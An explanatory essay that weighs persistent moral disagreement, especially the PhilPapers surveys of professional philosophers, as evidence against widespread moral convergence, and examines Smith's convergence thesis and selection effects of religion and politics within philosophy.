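# Persistent moral disagreement among philosophers and across cultures as evidence against convergence

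## What moral convergence means and how disagreement bears on it

*Moral convergence* means that different people's moral views come together under stated conditions, usually full information and plenty of time to reflect. People disagree about the morality of capital punishment, abortion, euthanasia and eating meat, both within societies and between them, and so do philosophers who have spent their careers on these questions. Disagreement that persists after study and reflection raises the question of whether people would come to agree under better conditions.

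Many writers since antiquity have used moral disagreement to argue about whether moral truths exist. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Disagreement* (2021) gives the example of Sextus Empiricus, who observed that one person thinks bad what another thinks good, and concluded that nothing is good or bad by nature. Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025), by Fin Moorhouse and William MacAskill, asks how likely the future is to bring *WAM-convergence* (widespread, accurate and motivational convergence), in which most people with power reach the correct view of what is good and are moved to promote it. Moorhouse and MacAskill ask this because they think that only a narrow range of futures captures most of the value humanity could achieve. If most powerful people came to see the good and aimed at it, humanity could deliberately bring about one of those futures. Otherwise,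 a very good future would probably depend on bargains between people who want different things.

Agreement can spread without being accurate. In *Moral Disagreement and Arational Convergence*, Hassan cites a 1936 experiment by M. A. Sherif in which people in a dark room watched a spot of light that appeared to move. Their reports of the movement were very different at first but converged once they had to share them with a group. Hassan suggests that they feared standing out, and that moral views may converge for the same reason.

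People can also hold accurate moral beliefs without being motivated by them. Many believe that they ought to give more to charity and don't. Moorhouse and MacAskill also have a demanding kind of motivation in mind. A person must want what is good, whatever that turns out to be (philosophers call this wanting the good *de dicto*). Someone who helps the poor and thinks this is the best thing to do does not have this motivation if she would carry on even after learning that something else was better.

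Evidence about disagreement therefore bears more on some parts of WAM-convergence than on others. If two people give incompatible answers to a question that has one right answer, at least one of them is wrong. Lasting disagreement therefore limits how accurate people can be as a group. If opinion splits evenly between two such answers, at most half the people can be right. Agreement doesn't guarantee any accuracy, since people who agree can all be wrong. Surveys of what people believe also provide almost no evidence about their motivation.

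### Derivative and fundamental disagreement

A *derivative disagreement* is a moral disagreement that would vanish if the parties agreed on the non-moral facts and made no errors of reasoning. A *fundamental disagreement* would remain even then. Some philosophers call fundamental disagreements "radical" or "deep".

Suppose Ruth supports legalising euthanasia and Daniel opposes it, but they care about the same things to the same degree: sparing dying patients pain and protecting frail people from pressure to die. Daniel predicts that within ten years of legalisation many elderly patients will ask for death because they feel like a burden. Ruth predicts that safeguards will prevent this. Their apparently moral dispute is about what legalisation would lead to, so good data from places that have changed the law could end it. Forethought gives euthanasia as an example of an issue on which two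 people may disagree only about the consequences for society.

Now suppose that Ruth and Daniel accept exactly the same forecast of how many people will ask, how many will have felt pressure, and how much pain the law will prevent. Ruth holds that a competent adult's authority over her own death outweighs the harm to the few who felt pressed. Daniel gives that authority some weight, but gives more to protecting those few. Since they already agree on the forecast, more statistics won't settle their disagreement. It is fundamental unless one of them has made a mistake in reasoning.

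Real disputes are usually a mixture, so it is useful to ask how much of the disagreement would be resolved. Some apparent disputes are not disagreements. If one society accepts polygamy and another condemns it, but each is judging only what suits its own conditions, their judgments are compatible, and both may even be applying the same principle to different circumstances. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that the philosopher J. L. Mackie noted this possibility and thought it of little importance.

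### Three explanations and what each predicts

Moral disagreements may last because some people are wrong about non-moral facts, such as whether the death penalty deters crime or what animals feel. Philosophers who think that people can know moral truths often give this explanation. But Smyth (2019), in *Moral disagreement and non-moral ignorance*, criticises the claim that ignorance of non-moral facts produces many false moral beliefs, and holds that the failure of human populations to converge is harder to explain than philosophers often suppose.

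Moral disagreement can also come from faulty, incomplete or biased reasoning. People stop thinking too early, and they lean towards conclusions that suit them. Self-interest makes people resist moral views that would condemn their own behaviour, which might be why people disagree more about ethics than about subjects where nobody's conduct is at stake. Prejudice and lack of imagination also impair moral reasoning.

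The remaining explanation is that people have different basic values, as Ruth and Daniel do in the second version of their dispute.

These explanations make different predictions about what happens when conditions improve:

| Explanation | People get better information | People have more expertise | People reflect for longer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Factual error | Views draw together, provided people believe the information | Those who know the relevant facts agree more than the public does | Little changes, unless reflection sends people to check their facts |
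| Faulty or partial reasoning | Little changes | Those with training in moral reasoning agree more and contradict themselves less | Views draw together as people find and mend their mistakes |
| Different basic values | People agree on the facts and still disagree on the verdict | Experts stay divided, with better arguments on each side | Views stay apart, or move further apart as people work out what their values imply |

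No one has observed a fully informed, fully rational person, so claims about *idealised reflection* (reflection with full information, consistency and ample time) are extrapolated from the effects of small improvements in ordinary people's conditions. People whose views do not change after an afternoon of discussion might still change them after a decade of it. Convergence after a debate fits the reasoning explanation only if the arguments caused it. Hassan lists other possible causes: a gifted speaker, the wish not to dissent, or a dominant group that controls the terms on which everyone else has to argue.

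The middle row also has a difficulty, because the need for consistency alone doesn't determine which view a person should revise. Suppose Daniel accepts that a patient may refuse a ventilator because her body is her own, but denies that anyone may choose the time of their death. Those views are in tension. He can restore consistency by accepting euthanasia, doubting the right to refuse the ventilator, or finding a principle that distinguishes the cases. Two people who start from different convictions may resolve the tension in opposite ways. Philosophers call the method of adjusting principles and judgments about cases until they fit *reflective equilibrium*, and *The Argument From Moral Disagreement* expresses doubt that it would lead people to agree.

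Philosophers disagree even about what counts as an error. Many treat the influence of emotion on a moral judgment as a distortion, while others think emotions help people notice what matters. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy warns that any confident estimate of how much disagreement is fundamental may be premature until someone has a complete and agreed list of such errors. That seems right for precise estimates, but evidence can still favour one row of the table over another in a particular dispute.

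Moral philosophers are an obvious group to examine because they have training and time, and they know each other's arguments. Sampson, in *The Self-Undermining Arguments from Disagreement*, explains why their disagreements are a bigger problem than the public's for anyone who believes in moral truth. The standard explanation of public disagreement is that most people are less than ideal moral inquirers because they are ignorant, biased or lacking in sympathy. That explanation is much harder to apply to philosophers, whose job is to overcome those failings.

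Yet philosophers disagree about the foundations of ethics, where there are three competing families of theory. According to *consequentialism*, an act is right if its results are good enough, or the best available. *Deontology* centres on duties and constraints, so some acts are wrong even when they would produce the better result. *Virtue ethics* centres on character, on what a compassionate or just person would do. In the case of Ruth and Daniel, a consequentialist weighs the pain prevented against the pressure caused, a deontologist asks whether a doctor may ever intentionally kill a patient who consents, and a virtue ethicist asks what a compassionate person would do for the dying. Philosophers within any of these families can still reach different answers about the law.

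Derek Parfit, who hoped for convergence, argued in 1984 that it was too early to count moral disagreement as evidence against it. He said that religious belief had held back free moral reasoning for most of history, and that non-religious ethics was a young subject that might yet reach agreement.

### Realism and antirealism

*Moral realism* is the view that some moral claims are true independently of what anyone thinks or wants. *Moral antirealism*, the denial of realism, takes several forms. Non-cognitivists hold that a moral judgment is an attitude, such as a dislike or a desire, and so is neither true nor false. Error theorists hold that moral judgments are mistaken beliefs. Relativists hold that moral claims are true only relative to the standards of a person or a society. Sampson defends realism together with the claim that people are justified in believing some moral propositions.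 This addition matters because disagreement might undermine moral knowledge without showing that there are no moral truths.

Antirealists have often treated lasting disagreement as evidence for their side. The argument needs a further premise, because the existence of moral facts doesn't by itself imply anything about how many people will find them. David Wiggins supplied one: "If X is true, then X will under favourable circumstances command convergence." Given this premise, realists should expect people who reason well in good conditions to agree, and persistent disagreement among such people is evidence against realism.

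A realist can answer that conditions have never favoured convergence, or can deny that realism requires it. *An Alternative to Relativism* defends divergentism, on which a person can reject relativism and still allow that some moral disagreements would remain after every error was corrected. Sampson replies that arguments from disagreement rest on philosophical premises that philosophers dispute just as fiercely, so by the arguments' own standard nobody should trust them.

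Convergence would not by itself show that there are moral facts, either. Bernard Williams thought that human beings might well converge in their ethical outlook, but that it would be a mistake to explain this by moral facts, as we explain agreement among physicists by physical facts. Shared psychology or shared institutions could produce the same convergence.

We can estimate how far people would converge without first settling whether moral realism is true, a question that divides philosophers. For readers who find realism confused, Moorhouse and MacAskill suggest asking whether beings with very different starting points would end up with the same ethical views, or only beings who began close together. They go on to argue that WAM-convergence is unlikely whether or not realism is true. But the meaning of "accurate" does depend on realism. For a realist it means matching the moral truth,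 while for one kind of antirealist it can only mean something like matching what she herself would endorse after reflecting in the way she thinks best.

### Smith's convergence thesis

Michael Smith gives the best-known modern defence of convergence in *The Moral Problem* (1994), where he argues that fully rational and informed people would agree. As Sobel (1999) explains in *Do the desires of rational agents converge?*, being "fully rational" requires having no false beliefs, having all the relevant true ones, and deliberating correctly, which includes using one's imagination and wanting one's desires to be coherent. The definition doesn't specify which moral conclusions such a person must reach. If it did, the thesis would be true by definition, and we would learn nothing from it about the power of reasoning.

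Smith meant every possible rational agent, not just every human being. If humans agreed only because they all happened to want pleasure, beings who wanted something else would have a different morality, which is the relativism he was trying to avoid. WAM-convergence requires less in one respect, since it concerns only most people with power, who share a species and a good deal of history. It requires more in another, because its narrow target calls for what Sobel describes as thick agreement, meaning agreement on particular things to want. Thin agreement, such as everyone wanting to live a good life, is easy to find but settles very little.

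Smith was optimistic about convergence for three reasons. People already agree about a great deal. Moral argument helped to end past disagreements, such as the one over slavery, that had looked as stubborn as today's. And present disputes that look hopeless often have a cause, such as poor reasoning, that would not affect fully rational people.

The appeal to history is the weakest of these. Sobel objects that past arguments often contained errors of fact and logic, addressed people in no position to challenge them, and succeeded between parties who already shared a moral vocabulary. Smith needs a string of cases in which radically different cultures came to agree because of reasoning. Sobel also takes up Parfit's hope, which Smith shared, and argues that if religion held moral reasoning back, then the many agreements people reached through religion are poor evidence of what reasoning can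 do.

Smith has since given up his original argument. In *Rethinking the Moral Problem*, Smith (2024) imagines two excellent philosophers, Shinger and Shcanlon, based on Peter Singer, a utilitarian, and T. M. Scanlon, a contractualist. Each studies the other's premises, rejects them on grounds that satisfy him, and reaches a stable and coherent position. One ends up a utilitarian and the other a kind of deontologist. To say that one of them is not fully rational, Smith would have to show that this philosopher's premises lacked credibility. He found no way to do so without assuming which moral view ideal reasoners would reach, which is what the argument was supposed to establish.

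He now defends a more limited convergence on other grounds. He argues that an ideal agent reliably does what she has most reason to do, and that her reliability is more secure if she and everyone around her have two desires. One is that all agents have the capacities to gain knowledge and satisfy their desires. The other is not to interfere when people use those capacities. All ideal agents would therefore share a reason to help and a reason not to interfere, but could otherwise want anything. A critic can deny that being ideal as an agent has anything to do with being moral.

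Even if Smith's argument succeeds, he accepts that the content and weights of the two reasons remain very vague, and he expects that people would still need social rules to make them definite. Ruth and Daniel could both accept a reason to help the dying and a reason not to interfere with their choices, and still disagree about the law.

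## What surveys of professional philosophers show

Smith's two imaginary philosophers studied each other's arguments and still reached rival theories. *The 2020 PhilPapers Survey*, by David Bourget and David Chalmers, reports the views of 1,785 philosophers on 100 questions, about 30 of them on ethics, politics and other matters of value. If training in argument tends to bring people's moral views together, philosophers should agree on at least some of the questions about value.

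### How the surveys worked

Bourget and Chalmers ran their first survey in 2009 through PhilPapers, an online index of philosophical research, and published the results as *What do philosophers believe?* in 2014. The 931 philosophers who answered the survey's 30 questions came from 99 departments, mostly highly ranked ones, in North America, Europe and Australasia.

The 2020 survey was much broader. Bourget and Chalmers invited all 6,112 regular faculty in philosophy departments with at least four members and a bachelor's program in Australia, Canada, Ireland, New Zealand, the UK and the US. They also invited 1,573 philosophers who had published in English and worked in similar departments elsewhere. Of the 7,685 people invited, 1,785 (23%) completed the survey, and they may not be typical of those who didn't. The questions came from Western and mostly English-language traditions, so the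 survey provides little evidence of what philosophers who write in Chinese or Arabic think.

Everyone answered 40 main questions and ten drawn at random from another 60, and could then answer the rest. The main questions included those on ethical theory, trolley cases and eating animals. Those on abortion, capital punishment and well-being were among the other 60, so fewer people answered them (1,122 for abortion, compared with 1,741 for ethical theory).

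For each question, respondents could say they "accept" a view or "lean toward" it. The headline percentages combine the two, so they include tentative preferences as well as firm convictions. Respondents could also endorse several views at once, which is why there are two sets of figures. Someone who leans toward both deontology and virtue ethics counts under each in the *inclusive* percentages, which can therefore add up to more than 100. The *exclusive* percentages cover only people who endorsed a single view. Both sets omit people who skipped the question or said they didn't know enough about it.

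In June 2026 the survey site's list of publications, PhilPapers' *2009 and 2020 articles*, included nothing on a later survey.

### Ethical theory and metaethics

No ethical theory comes close to a majority. According to PhilPapers' *Survey Results*, 37.0% of respondents accept or lean toward virtue ethics, 32.1% deontology and 30.6% consequentialism. These figures include respondents who chose more than one theory. Only 25.0% chose virtue ethics alone, 21.4% consequentialism alone and 19.7% deontology alone. About 15% endorsed some combination, and a few wrote in pluralism or particularism (the view that morality doesn't rest on general principles).

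Two people picked at random from those who chose exactly one theory would hold the same theory about 34% of the time, compared with 33% if the group were evenly divided among the three theories. So philosophers who pick a theory are split almost as evenly as possible. If one of the three theories is true and the others false, at most 38% of these people hold the true one.

Respondents agree more about well-being, meaning what makes a life go well for the person living it. About half (53.2%) favour an objective list theory, which says that things like friendship and knowledge are good for someone whether or not she wants or enjoys them. Another 18.6% think that well-being is getting what one wants, and 12.7% think that it depends only on the quality of one's experiences. When asked a related question, whether they would enter an "experience machine" that could give them any experiences they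 liked while cutting them off from the real world, 76.9% said no and 13.3% said yes.

On metaethics, 62.1% accept or lean toward moral realism and 26.1% toward antirealism. Most of these philosophers therefore think there are moral truths, even though they are so evenly divided over which theory describes them. The realists also disagree about what moral facts are. On a more detailed question, 31.6% favoured naturalist realism, on which moral facts are part of the natural world, and 26.6% favoured non-naturalism, on which they are something beyond it. Another 20.8% favoured constructivism, which makes moral truth depend in some way on the standpoint of people reasoning about what to do.

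Philosophers are also divided almost equally about moral motivation, which matters for WAM-convergence. Internalists (41.0%) think that anyone who sincerely judges an act to be right is at least somewhat motivated to do it. Externalists (39.3%) think that a person can make the judgment and not care. Experts therefore don't agree that accurate moral beliefs would bring any motivation with them.

In the same survey, 70.2% of respondents said that two people with the same evidence can rationally disagree, and 19.4% said they can't. The question wasn't specifically about ethics, but anyone who thinks this is true in ethics too should doubt that full information and good reasoning guarantee agreement.

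### Particular moral problems

In the switch version of the trolley problem, a runaway trolley will kill five people unless someone turns it onto a side track, where it will kill one. In the PhilPapers survey, 63.4% of respondents said that one ought to switch and 13.3% said that one ought not to. Another 7.7% were undecided, 6.2% thought there was no fact of the matter, and 5.1% found the question too unclear to answer. The question asked what one *ought* to do, which poorly suits people who think either choice is permissible.

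In the footbridge version, the only way to save the five is to push a man off a bridge into the trolley's path. 56.0% say not to push and 22.0% say to push. Almost everyone who says to push also says to switch, so the dispute is mostly about whether the difference between the cases matters. Consequentialists have a reason to treat the cases alike, since acting kills one person and saves five in both. They are more likely to favor pushing, but the correlation is only 0.42, so a philosopher's theory only roughly predicts her verdict.

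Some of the disagreement about switching is probably noise. Among people who took a side, about 78% favoured switching if they saw the footbridge case first, compared with about 89% if they saw the switch case first. Those who saw the footbridge case first and refused to push were more likely to refuse to switch as well. The order of the questions is not a good reason to answer either one differently, so this is some evidence that faulty reasoning explains disagreement, at least in trolley cases.

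The more practical questions had mixed results:

- On eating animals, 48.0% think that it is permissible in ordinary circumstances to eat both meat and animal products such as milk and eggs. 26.5% reject meat but allow the products, and 18.4% reject both.
- On abortion in the first trimester with no special circumstances, 81.7% say that it is permissible and 13.1% that it is not.
- On capital punishment, 75.1% say that it is impermissible and 17.7% that it is permissible.
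- On human genetic engineering, 64.2% say that it is permissible and 19.5% that it is not.

### Why theory divides philosophers more than abortion does

Among respondents who took a side on first-trimester abortion, two drawn at random agree about 76% of the time. This figure isn't directly comparable with the 34% for ethical theory, because the abortion question had two answers and the theory question had three. An even split would give 50% agreement on abortion, far below the actual figure, and 33% on ethical theory, almost exactly the actual figure.

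One reason is that rival theories often support the same verdict. A consequentialist may oppose the death penalty because she doubts that it deters murder, a deontologist because he thinks the state must not kill a prisoner who is no longer a threat, and a virtue ethicist because she thinks it expresses vengeance. All three would give the same answer on a survey. Philosophers argue about theories by looking for cases where the theories give different verdicts, such as the footbridge case, and these are a small and strange part of moral life.

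If this is right, the agreement is real but could be fragile. The consequentialist's opposition depends on a belief about deterrence. If good evidence showed that executions prevent many murders, she might come to support them while the other two still opposed them. Better information would then create a moral disagreement. New circumstances could too, because people who agree about every familiar case for different reasons might disagree about an unfamiliar one. A future very different from the present would contain many unfamiliar cases.

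The wording of the questions also affects how much agreement the surveys find. Bourget and Chalmers asked about early abortion with no complications, and a question about the sixth month would probably have divided respondents more. Questions about ethical theory have no comparably easy version. The respondents also lean secular and left-wing, which could produce agreement about abortion and the death penalty without moral reasoning.

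Philosophers disagree about practical questions as well as theoretical ones, and they are badly split on whether it is wrong to eat animals. Someone who thinks it is wrong has to hold that about half of her colleagues are doing something wrong, or at least defending it. Agreement on a practical question seems to depend on whether the main considerations favor the same answer on most theories, and for meat they don't do so even within a single theory. Consequentialists who agree that suffering is bad can still disagree about how much a chicken suffers and how much its suffering counts.

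### Do specialists in ethics agree more?

Most respondents don't work on ethics, and some may have studied it only briefly as students, so specialists in ethics may agree with each other more than the rest do. Bourget and Chalmers compared respondents who listed a field as one of their specialities with everyone else, leaving out "other" answers.

| Speciality | View | Specialists | Other philosophers |
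|---|---|---|---|
| Normative ethics | Deontology | 49% | 37% |
| Normative ethics | Switch the trolley | 88% | 82% |
| Normative ethics | Push the man | 24% | 29% |
| Normative ethics | Morality rests on general principles | 76% | 59% |
| Applied ethics | Eating meat and animal products is permissible | 41% | 55% |
| Metaethics | Moral judgments are beliefs, not attitudes (cognitivism) | 83% | 77% |

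Specialists in normative ethics agree more about the trolley cases than other philosophers do. Two specialists who took a side would agree about switching roughly 79% of the time, against 71% for two non-specialists, and about pushing 63% of the time, against 58%. The faulty-reasoning explanation predicts this difference, but it is small. Deontology is more popular among specialists than among other philosophers, but fewer than half of specialists favor it.

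A modest majority of specialists in applied ethics think it is wrong to eat meat, while most of their colleagues think it is not. The specialists are about as divided as their colleagues, so expertise here seems to go with a different answer rather than with consensus. Bourget and Chalmers's list of statistically significant differences includes nothing on moral realism, abortion or capital punishment.

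None of this shows that studying ethics changed anyone's mind. People who already care about animals may be more likely to go into applied ethics, and people who like general principles may be more likely to choose a career looking for them.

### What changed between 2009 and 2020

Current disagreement would be weaker evidence against convergence if philosophers were slowly coming to agree. The PhilPapers surveys allow several ways to check, including comparing similar departments in 2009 and 2020 and comparing the answers of people who took both surveys. Both comparisons use exclusive percentages, which count respondents who endorsed one option and no other, because the 2009 survey gave people fewer ways to endorse combinations.

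Bourget and Chalmers measure change by *swing*, the change in support for an answer minus the average change across all answers to that question. This corrects for the general rise in people who picked none of the options. Among people who answered both surveys, most swings were under 2 points. The largest was 5.9 points, toward not switching in the trolley problem. Support for switching fell from 74.8% to 67.4%, and support for not switching rose from 6.2% to 10.7%.

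Ethics accounts for several of the other large swings in this group. Virtue ethics gained 4.4 points, non-cognitivism gained 4.2, and consequentialism lost 4.0. These shifts did not bring the group closer to agreement. The chance that two members who took a side on the trolley problem would agree fell from about 86% in 2009 to about 76% in 2020. For ethical theory, it went from about 35% to 34%.

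Small swings don't prove that few people changed their minds, though, since moves in opposite directions cancel out. If a tenth of consequentialists had become deontologists and an equal number of deontologists had become consequentialists, the swing would be zero. Bourget and Chalmers think the figures support the common impression that philosophers rarely change their views, which is plausible, but net figures can't prove it. They do show that no argument published in those years pulled this group strongly toward one side.

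The comparison of departments looks similar. Support for moral realism rose from 56.4% to 59.9%. Consequentialism and deontology each fell by 2 or 3 points, virtue ethics stayed at 18.2%, and more people chose something else. Externalism about moral motivation became more popular than internalism.

A profession's views can also change because older members retire. Of all the answers in the 2020 survey, veganism has the strongest correlation with being young (0.27). If today's young philosophers keep their views, opposition to eating animals will grow among philosophers even if nobody changes their mind. That would be convergence of a sort, but we couldn't credit it to reflection without knowing why the young philosophers hold these views.

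### Are moral questions special?

The survey lets us test the common assumption that ethics is unusually contentious by comparing it with other parts of philosophy. The table below gives the chance that two randomly drawn respondents agree, counting only those who chose exactly one answer. These illustrative figures are calculated from PhilPapers' exclusive percentages.

| Answers offered | Even split | Moral questions | Some non-moral questions |
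|---|---|---|---|
| Two | 50% | Abortion 76%, switch 72%, capital punishment 69%, footbridge 60%, moral realism 58% | Scientific realism 72%, existence of God 66%, whether the mind is physical 53%, whether abstract objects such as numbers exist 50% |
| Three | 33% | Well-being 50%, eating animals 40%, ethical theory 34% | Existence of the external world 79%, free will 50%, nature of truth 46%, personal identity 42% |

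Moral questions as a group are about as divisive as other philosophical questions. Philosophers agree more about abortion than about whether the mind is physical, and they agree roughly as much about well-being as about free will. Ethical theory is an exception, with the most even split of all the survey's three-answer questions, though the question of how to analyse knowledge is split almost as evenly.

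Philosophers are split about evenly on whether numbers exist, although the answer wouldn't require anyone to change how they live. This is evidence against the suggestion that people disagree about ethics mainly because their own conduct is at stake. It is also evidence against treating every lasting disagreement as a clash of basic values, since it's hard to see what values would divide people about numbers. A simpler explanation for both subjects is that the questions are difficult and no experiment or proof would force the losing side to give up. That could be true of ethics even if everyone had the same basic values.

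Moral realists can reply that if lasting disagreement among experts shows that there are no moral facts, it seems to show that there are no facts about the mind or free will either, and few people want to draw that conclusion. But the comparison only suggests that philosophers have trouble finding the truth in ethics for the same reasons that they have trouble in other areas. It doesn't make them any more reliable.

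### Chalmers and Stoljar on philosophical progress

Chalmers concludes from this kind of evidence that there has not been large collective convergence to the truth on the big questions of philosophy. He argues that if philosophers as a group had converged on the true answers, they would by now largely agree, and they don't. In mathematics and the natural sciences, by contrast, experts have come to agree on the answers to many questions that once divided them.

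In the 2009 survey, more than 80% of respondents agreed on only one answer, that the external world exists and we can know about it. Six other answers had more than 60% support, including atheism, scientific realism and diverting the trolley in the trolley problem. No view passed 60% on the remaining 23 questions.

Chalmers's claim still allows for progress in philosophy. Philosophers can find better arguments, draw useful distinctions and show that some positions are untenable, and individuals may know the answers to big questions even if the profession as a whole doesn't accept them. Most of his respondents also think philosophy has made progress, with 41.7% saying a lot and 46.6% a little. Only 3.8% say there has been none.

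One worry is that the survey covers only questions that are still open. It has no question about whether slavery is permissible, for example. Aristotle argued that some people are slaves by nature, but philosophers today would presumably reject that view almost unanimously. A survey that leaves out the questions people have stopped arguing about understates moral agreement.

Daniel Stoljar develops a reply of this kind by distinguishing a topic from the particular questions philosophers ask about it. In his view, "the mind–body problem" names a series of different problems, not a single one that has gone unsolved since Descartes. He thinks philosophers have solved some of the earlier problems and moved on to new ones under the same name. Since they are always disagreeing about the current problem, they seem to have made no progress, even if they have answered one question after another. On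 this view, disagreement at any one time is poor evidence about progress over time.

Stoljar may well be right about progress, but WAM-convergence requires more than progress. If moral philosophers settled a question every fifty years and then divided over the next one, they would be making steady progress, but people who had to act at any particular time would still disagree about whatever was then in dispute. How much this matters depends on how important the open questions are. The choice between consequentialism and its rivals is important because it affects which outcomes people should aim at and what they may do to bring them about.

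His reply is compatible with convergence over a longer period. If philosophers have settled hard questions before, enough time might settle the present ones too, and eleven years of survey data can't rule that out. But philosophers have been arguing for a very long time about whether good results can justify any act, and the longer a question has stayed open despite serious attention, the less we should expect another few decades of the same kind of attention to resolve it.

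## How selection into philosophy distorts agreement

Among the philosophers who took a side in the 2020 PhilPapers survey, 86% think that abortion in the first trimester is permissible. How strongly their agreement supports that view depends on how they reached it. If they had started out with different views and the arguments had moved most of them to the same conclusion, their agreement would be a good sign that the arguments were strong. It would be a much weaker sign if most of them already held that conclusion when they took their first philosophy class.

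### How agreement can arise without good arguments

People who find philosophy's usual conclusions offensive or absurd may choose to study something else. Hiring committees pick from those who stayed, and may rate an argument more highly when they like its conclusion. Students in different departments read the same books and discuss the same examples, so they can pick up the same mistakes. Philosophers who disagree with their colleagues may keep quiet to protect their careers, which makes the majority look larger than it is and leaves their objections unheard.

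Several weak filters can together have a large effect. Suppose a quarter of beginning students oppose some practice and the rest accept it. At each of four stages (graduate admission, a first publication, a first job and tenure), the opponents are 20% less likely than the others to get through. Among those who remain at the end, support for the practice has risen from 75% to 88% without anyone changing their mind.

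Agreement within a field is weaker evidence when the field selects people for something that has little to do with how good their reasons are. Astronomy departments don't hire people who think the sun goes round the earth, and we don't trust astronomers any less for it. Astronomers can show that this selection is sound by predicting eclipses, but moral philosophers have no comparable test.

### Who the philosophers are

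Respondents to the 2020 PhilPapers survey are unusually secular. Of them, 66.9% accept or lean toward atheism and 18.9% accept or lean toward theism. They also lean left, with 53.0% favouring socialism and 29.5% capitalism, although the question didn't define either word, and "socialism" could mean anything from a generous welfare state to public ownership of industry.

Of the 1,785 respondents, 859 gave their nationality as American, and 1,004 work in the US. India and China, the world's two most populous countries, are not among the 25 most common nationalities. About 80% of respondents describe themselves as analytic philosophers, the dominant tradition in English-speaking departments. About 20% of those who gave their gender are women. Two thirds of those who named the country of their doctorate named the US, so many of them had fairly similar training.

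Philosophers were about as secular in 2009 as in 2020. In PhilPapers' *Preliminary Survey results*, 72.8% of respondents favoured atheism and 14.6% theism. In 2020, 74.2% of respondents in comparable departments favoured atheism. Among people who took both surveys, support for theism rose only from 10.1% to 10.7%. If working as a philosopher often changed people's belief in God, and more often in one direction than the other, these figures should have shifted more in eleven years. It seems more likely that philosophers differ from the public because of who goes into philosophy, or because of what happens to them as students.

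### Who answered the survey

Because fewer than a quarter of the invited philosophers completed the survey, Bourget and Chalmers compared the respondents with a database of almost everyone they had invited. Specialists in metaphysics and epistemology responded at about one and a half times the rate expected from their numbers, and women at about three quarters of it. To reduce this bias, Bourget and Chalmers gave more weight to women and under-represented specialities. The 60 additional questions had a second bias, because people who chose to answer more than the required 50 were not typical respondents. To remove it, they used only the answers people gave as part of their required 50.

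Most of the corrections are small. The percentages here count people who skipped a question, so they are a little lower than the headline figures.

| View | Before weighting | After weighting |
|---|---|---|
| Early abortion is permissible | 79.0% | 77.7% |
| Capital punishment is impermissible | 73.9% | 75.4% |
| Human genetic engineering is permissible | 56.3% | 53.1% |
| Switch the trolley | 61.7% | 58.6% |
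| Moral realism | 59.8% | 57.7% |
| Virtue ethics | 36.1% | 38.3% |
| Atheism | 66.4% | 64.9% |

Correcting for nonresponse moved only two answers in the survey by more than 5 points, and neither was about ethics. But Bourget and Chalmers could correct only for what they knew about the people who didn't respond. They knew roughly what those people worked on and could guess their gender from their first names, but they didn't know their religion or politics. They chose not to correct for the region each person worked in, which they also knew, because it was only weakly related to people's views and they had too little data.

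Only a very large nonresponse bias could overturn the survey's majority on abortion. Among the philosophers who responded, 82% thought early abortion permissible. For the share among all invited philosophers to fall below half, only about 40% of those who didn't respond could hold that view. Most philosophers in these departments therefore probably do hold it. But reweighting the respondents cannot correct for who became a philosopher in the first place.

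### Politics, hiring and silence

*Ideological diversity, hostility, and discrimination in philosophy* (Peters, Honeycutt and colleagues, 2020) reports a survey of philosophers' politics and how they treat colleagues who disagree. The researchers recruited people in 2018 through PHILOS-L, an email list with almost 11,000 members in more than 60 countries. They kept 794 of the 1,069 participants after applying exclusion rules set in advance. Two thirds lived in Europe, 38% were graduate students and 29% were professors of some rank, so this is a different population from the one Bourget and Chalmers surveyed.

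It leans the same way, with 75% on the left, 11% moderate and 14% on the right. Less than a tenth of the list is in the sample, and people with strong feelings about politics may have been more likely to respond. But Peters and colleagues also cite a study of public voting records in several US states, which didn't depend on anyone's willingness to answer questions. Of the 375 philosophers in it, 87% were Democrats and 8% were Republicans.

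In the PHILOS-L sample, 59% of undergraduates, 75% of graduate students and 76% of professors were on the left. The undergraduate figure is unreliable, because there were only 41 undergraduates and those who join a professional email list are not typical students. Still, the small difference between graduate students and professors suggests that most of the selection or persuasion behind the leftward lean has happened by the time people start graduate school.

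Peters and colleagues asked respondents whether a candidate's politics would influence their choice between two equally qualified people for a job. Among left-leaning respondents, 56% were willing at least occasionally to discriminate against the right-leaning candidate, and 46% of right-leaning respondents were willing to discriminate against the left-leaning one. For reviewing papers, the figures were 32% for left-leaning respondents and 20% for right-leaning ones. Since there are about five people on the left for every one on the right, even equal willingness to discriminate would harm the careers of people on the right much more.

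These answers are about hypothetical decisions, and nobody checked them against real ones. Half of the respondents thought that discrimination against right-leaning people or views was not justified at all. The hostility also affects people on the left. In written comments, some Marxists and anarchists complained that the liberal majority shut them out, while some moderates on the left said they kept quiet around more radical colleagues. This would push philosophers toward the middle of their profession's range of views, which also produces agreement.

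Self-censorship may distort agreement among philosophers more than hiring does. On average, respondents said they would be more reluctant to defend their own argument if its conclusion leaned right than if it leaned left. Right-leaning respondents reported this reluctance almost as often as left-leaning ones. If philosophers act on it, students and colleagues will see fewer good arguments for conservative conclusions than philosophers could produce. Peters and colleagues think this is a serious problem for philosophy because philosophers can rarely test their claims by experiment and so depend on critics, who are scarce in a group that agrees too much at the start, to find their mistakes.

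### Philosophers of religion

Philosophy of religion shows how hard it is to tell selection from persuasion. In the PhilPapers survey, 78% of philosophers of religion who took a side were theists, compared with 17% of other philosophers. If expertise brings people closer to the truth, this gap looks like strong evidence for God, since philosophers of religion know the arguments best. Most atheist philosophers suppose instead that religious people are more likely to want to spend their careers thinking about God.

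The politics of philosophers of religion provide some evidence for the atheists' view that the field attracts people who are already religious. In the PHILOS-L sample, 41% of philosophers of religion were on the right and 46% on the left, compared with 14% and 78% of ethicists. Arguments for God's existence give people little reason to move to the right. But if the field draws on religious communities that are more conservative than philosophy departments, philosophers of religion should be both more religious and more conservative than their colleagues. However, the sample included only 61 philosophers of religion, and selection and persuasion could both be at work.

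Anyone who uses selection to explain away the theism of philosophers of religion should be willing to explain other majorities the same way. For example, perhaps people who already accept abortion are more comfortable in philosophy departments than people who don't.

### Do religion and politics explain the majorities?

Religion explains a lot about philosophers' views on abortion. The correlation between theism and thinking early abortion permissible is −0.65, one of the strongest in the survey. Bourget and Chalmers calculated it on a five-step scale, but treating both questions as yes-or-no gives a rough estimate that 98% of atheist philosophers and 44% of theist philosophers think early abortion permissible. If half of philosophers were theists and nothing else changed, the share who think it permissible would fall from 86% to about 71%, and if four fifths were theists, it would fall to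 a little over half.

This estimate assumes that the additional theists would think like the theists now in philosophy, who chose to work in a secular profession. Even so, much of the agreement about abortion seems to depend on the religious make-up of philosophy.

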